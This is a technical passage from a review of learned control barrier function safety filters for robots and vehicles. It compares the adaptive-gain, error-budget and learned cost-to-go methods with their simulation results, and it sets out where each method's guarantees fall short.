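| Inside a disk | One stable, one unstable | None observed |
| Outside a round obstacle | One stable | Apparently one, unstable |
| Among five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three stable, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

After training, every simulated trajectory stayed in the safe region and converged to the target. With a linear nominal controller, the round obstacle always creates at least one point other than the target where the system can come to rest. If such a point is unstable, it does little harm, because almost no trajectory ends there. The merged barrier in the third test can shrink the safe region but never enlarge it.

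The improvement must have come from $K$ and $R$, because the slope $\gamma$ cannot remove a resting point in this system. At a resting point $u^* = 0$, so the active condition $\nabla h^\top u^* + \gamma h = 0$ gives $h = 0$, which means the point is on the boundary. The class-K term $\gamma h$ is zero there, so the filtered motion on the boundary depends only on $K$, $R$ and the shape of $h$. The slope changes how fast trajectories approach the boundary, but not whether they then slide toward the resting point or away from it. Chen and colleagues do not report the trained slope and did not train the parameters separately.

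Their method does not handle actuator limits. The point in these tests can stop instantly and move at any speed, so every positive slope gives a valid barrier in continuous time. For a machine with limited brakes, the allowed set would need another inequality to guarantee a permitted action at every state. For the braking vehicle, this inequality is $k_1 \le a_{\max}/v_{\max}$, but most systems have no such formula. The method also does not constrain the slope to suit the time step. With 0.02 s steps, the simple limit on the slope is 50, ten times the initial value, and training could exceed it if the loss kept raising the slope.

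### Checking gains before the filter uses them

A controller without a formula for the safe gains can still test candidate gains from its current state. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* presents Online Adaptive CBF, the method that kept the simulated aircraft's gains low at high speed. Its network takes candidate gains as input and predicts what would happen if the filter used them, whereas a BarrierNet-style network outputs the gains that the filter will use.

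The training data come from simulated runs with random starts, obstacles and gains. Each run gets a risk score and a progress score, which is the time the robot spends moving toward the goal more slowly than a set speed. Runs that end in a collision or an infeasible program get a very high risk score. An ensemble of three networks learns to predict both scores, and each network also predicts how much the scores vary. The barrier function and the nominal controller stay fixed.

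During operation, the controller repeats these steps:

1. It samples candidate gains around the current ones.
2. It discards candidates for which the current state lies outside the region that the theorem covers.
3. It discards candidates on which the three networks disagree too much, since disagreement suggests that the situation is unlike the training data.
4. For the rest, it computes the average of the worst 5% of predicted risk scores and discards a candidate if any of the three networks puts this average above a threshold.
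5. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one with the best predicted progress.

The second step uses an exact calculation to reject any first gain that is too low to cover the current state, so a sudden gain change cannot put the robot outside the covered region. Since the gains stay constant between updates, the barrier condition needs no term for their derivative.

Let $b$ be the margin by which the action satisfies the barrier condition. The risk score in the fourth step is at least $\lambda_1 e^{-\lambda_2 b}$ at every moment of the run and for every obstacle, with $\lambda_1,\lambda_2 > 0$, so a score no higher than $\lambda_1$ implies $b \ge 0$ throughout. Each network predicts a normal distribution, for which the average of the worst 5% is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. If the threshold is 1, a candidate with a mean of 0.7 passes when the standard deviation is 0.1, which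 gives an average of 0.91, but fails when it is 0.2, which gives 1.11.

Gains are locally validated if the filter can satisfy the barrier condition with them over a finite horizon. If the time between updates is shorter than this horizon, each validation covers the whole time that the gains are in use.

The horizon must be long enough for the check to detect infeasibility. The vehicle from the previous section approaches at 3 m/s from 4 m away and can brake at up to 2 m/s². With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 10$, its program becomes infeasible after about 0.36 s, so a check over 0.3 s would accept these gains but one over 0.5 s would reject them. In the training simulations, the horizon is long enough for a successful run to reach the goal, where a stabilizing controller can keep the robot safe.

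Each table entry gives the percentage of 100 simulated trials that ended in a collision or an infeasible program, followed by the average arrival time in successful trials. The published results do not separate collisions from infeasibility.

| Controller | Wheeled robot | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Car among moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low gains | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s | 0%, 19.9 s |
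| Fixed high gains | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | 84%, 4.2 s |
| BarrierNet | 60%, 8.1 s | 29%, none arrived | Not tested | 75%, 4.0 s |
| Online Adaptive CBF | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

Online Adaptive CBF was about as safe as the low gains and took a third to two-thirds as long. In the car test, 15% of the runs with low gains also failed to reach the goal, without colliding. The simulated aircraft landed after about 9.95 s, compared with 13.45 s with fixed low gains.

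The fixed gains were extreme, though. For the wheeled robot, they let the barrier value fall by 1% or 35% per 0.05 s step, and for the quadrotors, by 1% or 99%. An intermediate fixed gain might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers did not test one.

BarrierNet's failures also have more than one possible cause. It was trained with slack and without actuator limits, then tested with the limits applied. It also used a one-step quadratic program, while Online Adaptive CBF planned several steps ahead in every test except the car test.

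When the networks received information only about the nearest obstacle, the failure rate rose from zero to 11% for the wheeled robot and the planar quadrotor, even though the disagreement and risk checks were the same. The checks can therefore pass dangerous gains if the networks lack relevant information.

The formal guarantee for the disagreement check does not rule this out. The researchers set the check's threshold from 200,000 simulated trajectories per system using conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to control an error rate. At least 95% of new trajectories of the same kind should stay below the threshold. This limits how often the controller rejects familiar situations, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones.

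The published algorithm also has no step for when every candidate gain fails. Safety therefore depends on accurate predictions and on at least one candidate passing at each update. Training on a task loss cannot loosen the filter directly, because predicted progress is only used to rank the candidates that have passed. However, if the networks underestimate the risk of some fast candidates, this ranking will tend to select them.

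### A budget for errors in the gains

Since the check relies on a trained predictor, the predictor's errors can cause errors in the gains. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how large these errors can be before the filter's program no longer has a solution. They also change how an earlier version of Online Adaptive CBF selects gains. Their rule takes a weighted average of all candidates, with much less weight on those with a high predicted risk, because a rule that picks the single best candidate can jump to very different gains after a tiny change in the predictions.

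Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of the predictor, $D$ the greatest distance between any two pairs of gains in the permitted range, and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty on predicted risk. The selected gains then differ from those that a perfect predictor would have given by at most $\kappa D\varepsilon$. Let $\mu(x)$ be the clearance with which the best available action meets the barrier condition at state $x$ under the correct gains. If the left side of the condition changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the gains, the program stays feasible whenever

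$$L\,\kappa\,D\,\varepsilon < \min_x \mu(x).$$

The proof reuses the action that was best under the correct gains. Under the shifted gains, this action still satisfies the condition with a margin of at least $\mu(x) - L\kappa D\varepsilon$, so the program has a solution.

The same reasoning applies to gains that change for any other cause, including gradient descent. At each state they can move by any distance less than $\mu/L$ without making the program infeasible. Suppose the braking vehicle is 3 m from the wall, closing at 2 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s² and both gains at 1. Full braking clears the condition by

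$$2 - 2(k_1+k_2) + 3k_1k_2 = 1.$$

For gains between 0.3 and 1.5, $L$ is about 3.5, so the gains may move by up to 0.28 in any direction. The nearest pair of gains that makes the program infeasible is 4/3 and 1/3, at a distance of 0.75, so the budget is safe here but covers less than half the distance to infeasibility.

A designer could turn this into a training rule by starting from verified gains and projecting every update back into the budget. This works only if the smallest clearance over all states is positive. On the edge of the covered region, the braking vehicle's clearance is $a_{\max} - k_1 v$. At top speed, this falls to zero when $k_1$ reaches its limit $a_{\max}/v_{\max}$, so a gain already at the limit has no budget.

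Li and colleagues prove a similar result for safety. It assumes that a reference controller with perfect predictions always satisfies the barrier condition by a known margin. For their wheeled robot, the result requires a margin of 78.3 with the original predictor and 47.7 with an improved one. But with their constants, switching between any two pairs of gains in the permitted range changes the condition's value by at most 10.8. A margin of 10.8 would therefore make every permitted choice of gains safe, even with a useless predictor, so the result adds no safety guarantee for this robot.

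The bound is useful only when $\kappa\varepsilon < 1$, which here means prediction errors below 2. Typical errors on test data were above this threshold, at 4.4 for the original predictor and 2.8 for the improved one. The proof also treats the gains in the barrier condition as constant, although the rule changes them with the state. It therefore omits the same derivative term as BarrierNet's two-stage condition.

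To improve the predictor, Li and colleagues scored each of the 1,050 training samples by how much it seemed to worsen predictions for high-risk cases. They removed the worst 10% and retrained, which cut the test error by 35.5%. The retrained model used 661 samples, which is 70% of the 945 that remained. This suggests that they split the cleaned data again into training and test sets. If so, the new test set may have lost its hardest cases too.

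In a layout with 16 obstacles, the method had no collisions when trained on the cleaned data and three when trained on the uncleaned data. Fixed low gains led to two collisions and fixed high gains to three. In 20 runs with a single obstacle, cleaning the data made no difference. The results are some evidence that better training data helps, but the safety bound did not certify any of these runs.

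### Learning outside the barrier condition

The safest place for a learned component is a part of the program that cannot affect the barrier condition. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to correct a weakness of ordinary filters, which make the smallest possible correction now even if a slightly larger one would avoid much bigger corrections later.

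They train a network $W(x)$ to estimate the total squared correction still to come from state $x$, assuming the best sequence of actions that the barrier permits. Write $x^+$ for the state that the model predicts one step after action $u$. The filter then solves

$$\min_{u,\,s}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h(x^+) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x),$$

$$W(x^+) - W(x) + \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \le \eta + s, \qquad s \ge 0,$$

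along with the actuator limits. The first constraint is the usual discrete-time barrier condition, and it has no slack. The left side of the second constraint measures how much more correction the action would cost in total than the best plan. With a perfect $W$, it is zero for the best action and never negative for a permitted one. The tolerance $\eta$ allows a small excess, and the slack $s$ allows a larger one at a price.

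This slack protects the guarantee. For any action that satisfies the barrier condition and the actuator limits, a large enough $s$ also satisfies the learned constraint, however wrong $W$ is. The new program therefore has a solution exactly when the ordinary filter has one. Every solution meets the original barrier condition, so a badly trained network can cause unnecessary corrections but not a violation of that condition. In discrete time, meeting the condition is enough for safety, and the theorem does not require a continuous controller.

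Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simplified quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles. They trained $W$ on 7,619 optimized trajectory costs from 800 starts and used 40 other starts to choose $\lambda = 20$ and $\eta = 0$. The final test used 100 further starts with the same obstacles.

| Filter | Mean total squared correction | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
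| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned constraint | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned constraint halved the total correction and reduced it in all 100 runs. Two more networks, trained from different random initial weights, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. All runs stayed safe and reached the goal.

In one example, the nominal command was permitted at the start, so the ordinary filter left it unchanged. The new filter immediately corrected it, with a squared correction size of 0.72, which lowered the predicted future cost by about the same amount. Over the whole flight, the total cost fell from 218.0 to 93.6, and the smallest clearance grew from 0.06 m to 0.22 m.

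Using the size of the correction as a loss pushes a trainable gain upward. Here that loss fell by half while the gain stayed at 0.20 per step, so a filter can interfere much less overall by acting earlier, without loosening the barrier condition. Like the weight matrix $G$, the learned constraint only affects which permitted action the filter chooses.

The improvement itself has a weaker guarantee than safety. Adding up the learned constraint over a run of $N$ steps gives

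$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\|u_k-u_{\text{nom},k}\|^2 \le W(x_0) - W(x_N) + N\eta + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} s_k,$$

because the values of $W$ at the intermediate states cancel. In the example flight, this bound was 100.67, well below the ordinary filter's 218.0. But the slack values are known only after the run, so the bound cannot promise an improvement in advance. The network also learns the costs for one fixed nominal controller. If a policy changed during joint training, the estimates would become outdated. Safety would not suffer, but the corrections could become larger than necessary.

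The safety theorem still assumes that a permitted action exists at every state in the safe set, and the test system does not fully satisfy this. Its barrier is the clearance plus 0.6 s times the clearance's rate of change. At a head-on closing speed of 3.3 m/s, the highest forward speed among the test starts, the barrier value is zero at a clearance of 1.98 m. The quadrotor would need to command 4.2 m/s² away from the obstacle to satisfy the barrier condition there, but its horizontal limit is 3.2 m/s² along each axis. None of the 100 runs reached such a state. Keeping the learned part outside the barrier condition preserves any guarantee the original filter had, but does not fix an invalid barrier.

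### What the methods train and assume

Only Chen and colleagues have trained a nominal controller and the filter's parameters together on a task loss. All the guarantees assume an accurate model of the system.

| Method | What training changes | What stays fixed | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or projection | Gains within set bounds | $h$ and the bounds | Every gain in the range is valid; the first gain of a multi-stage barrier stays constant |
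| Safe gradient flow | Linear nominal controller, slope, weight matrix | $h$ | No actuator limits; training starts with allowed parameters; the step size is small enough |
| Online Adaptive CBF | Predictor that accepts or rejects gains | $h$, nominal controller | Predictions are accurate; an acceptable candidate exists at every update |
| Error budget | Predictor that selects gains | $h$, selection rule | A safe reference controller has a known margin; errors stay within the budget at every state |
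| Non-myopic filter | Estimate of future corrections | $h$, gain, nominal controller | The barrier condition has a solution at every safe state |
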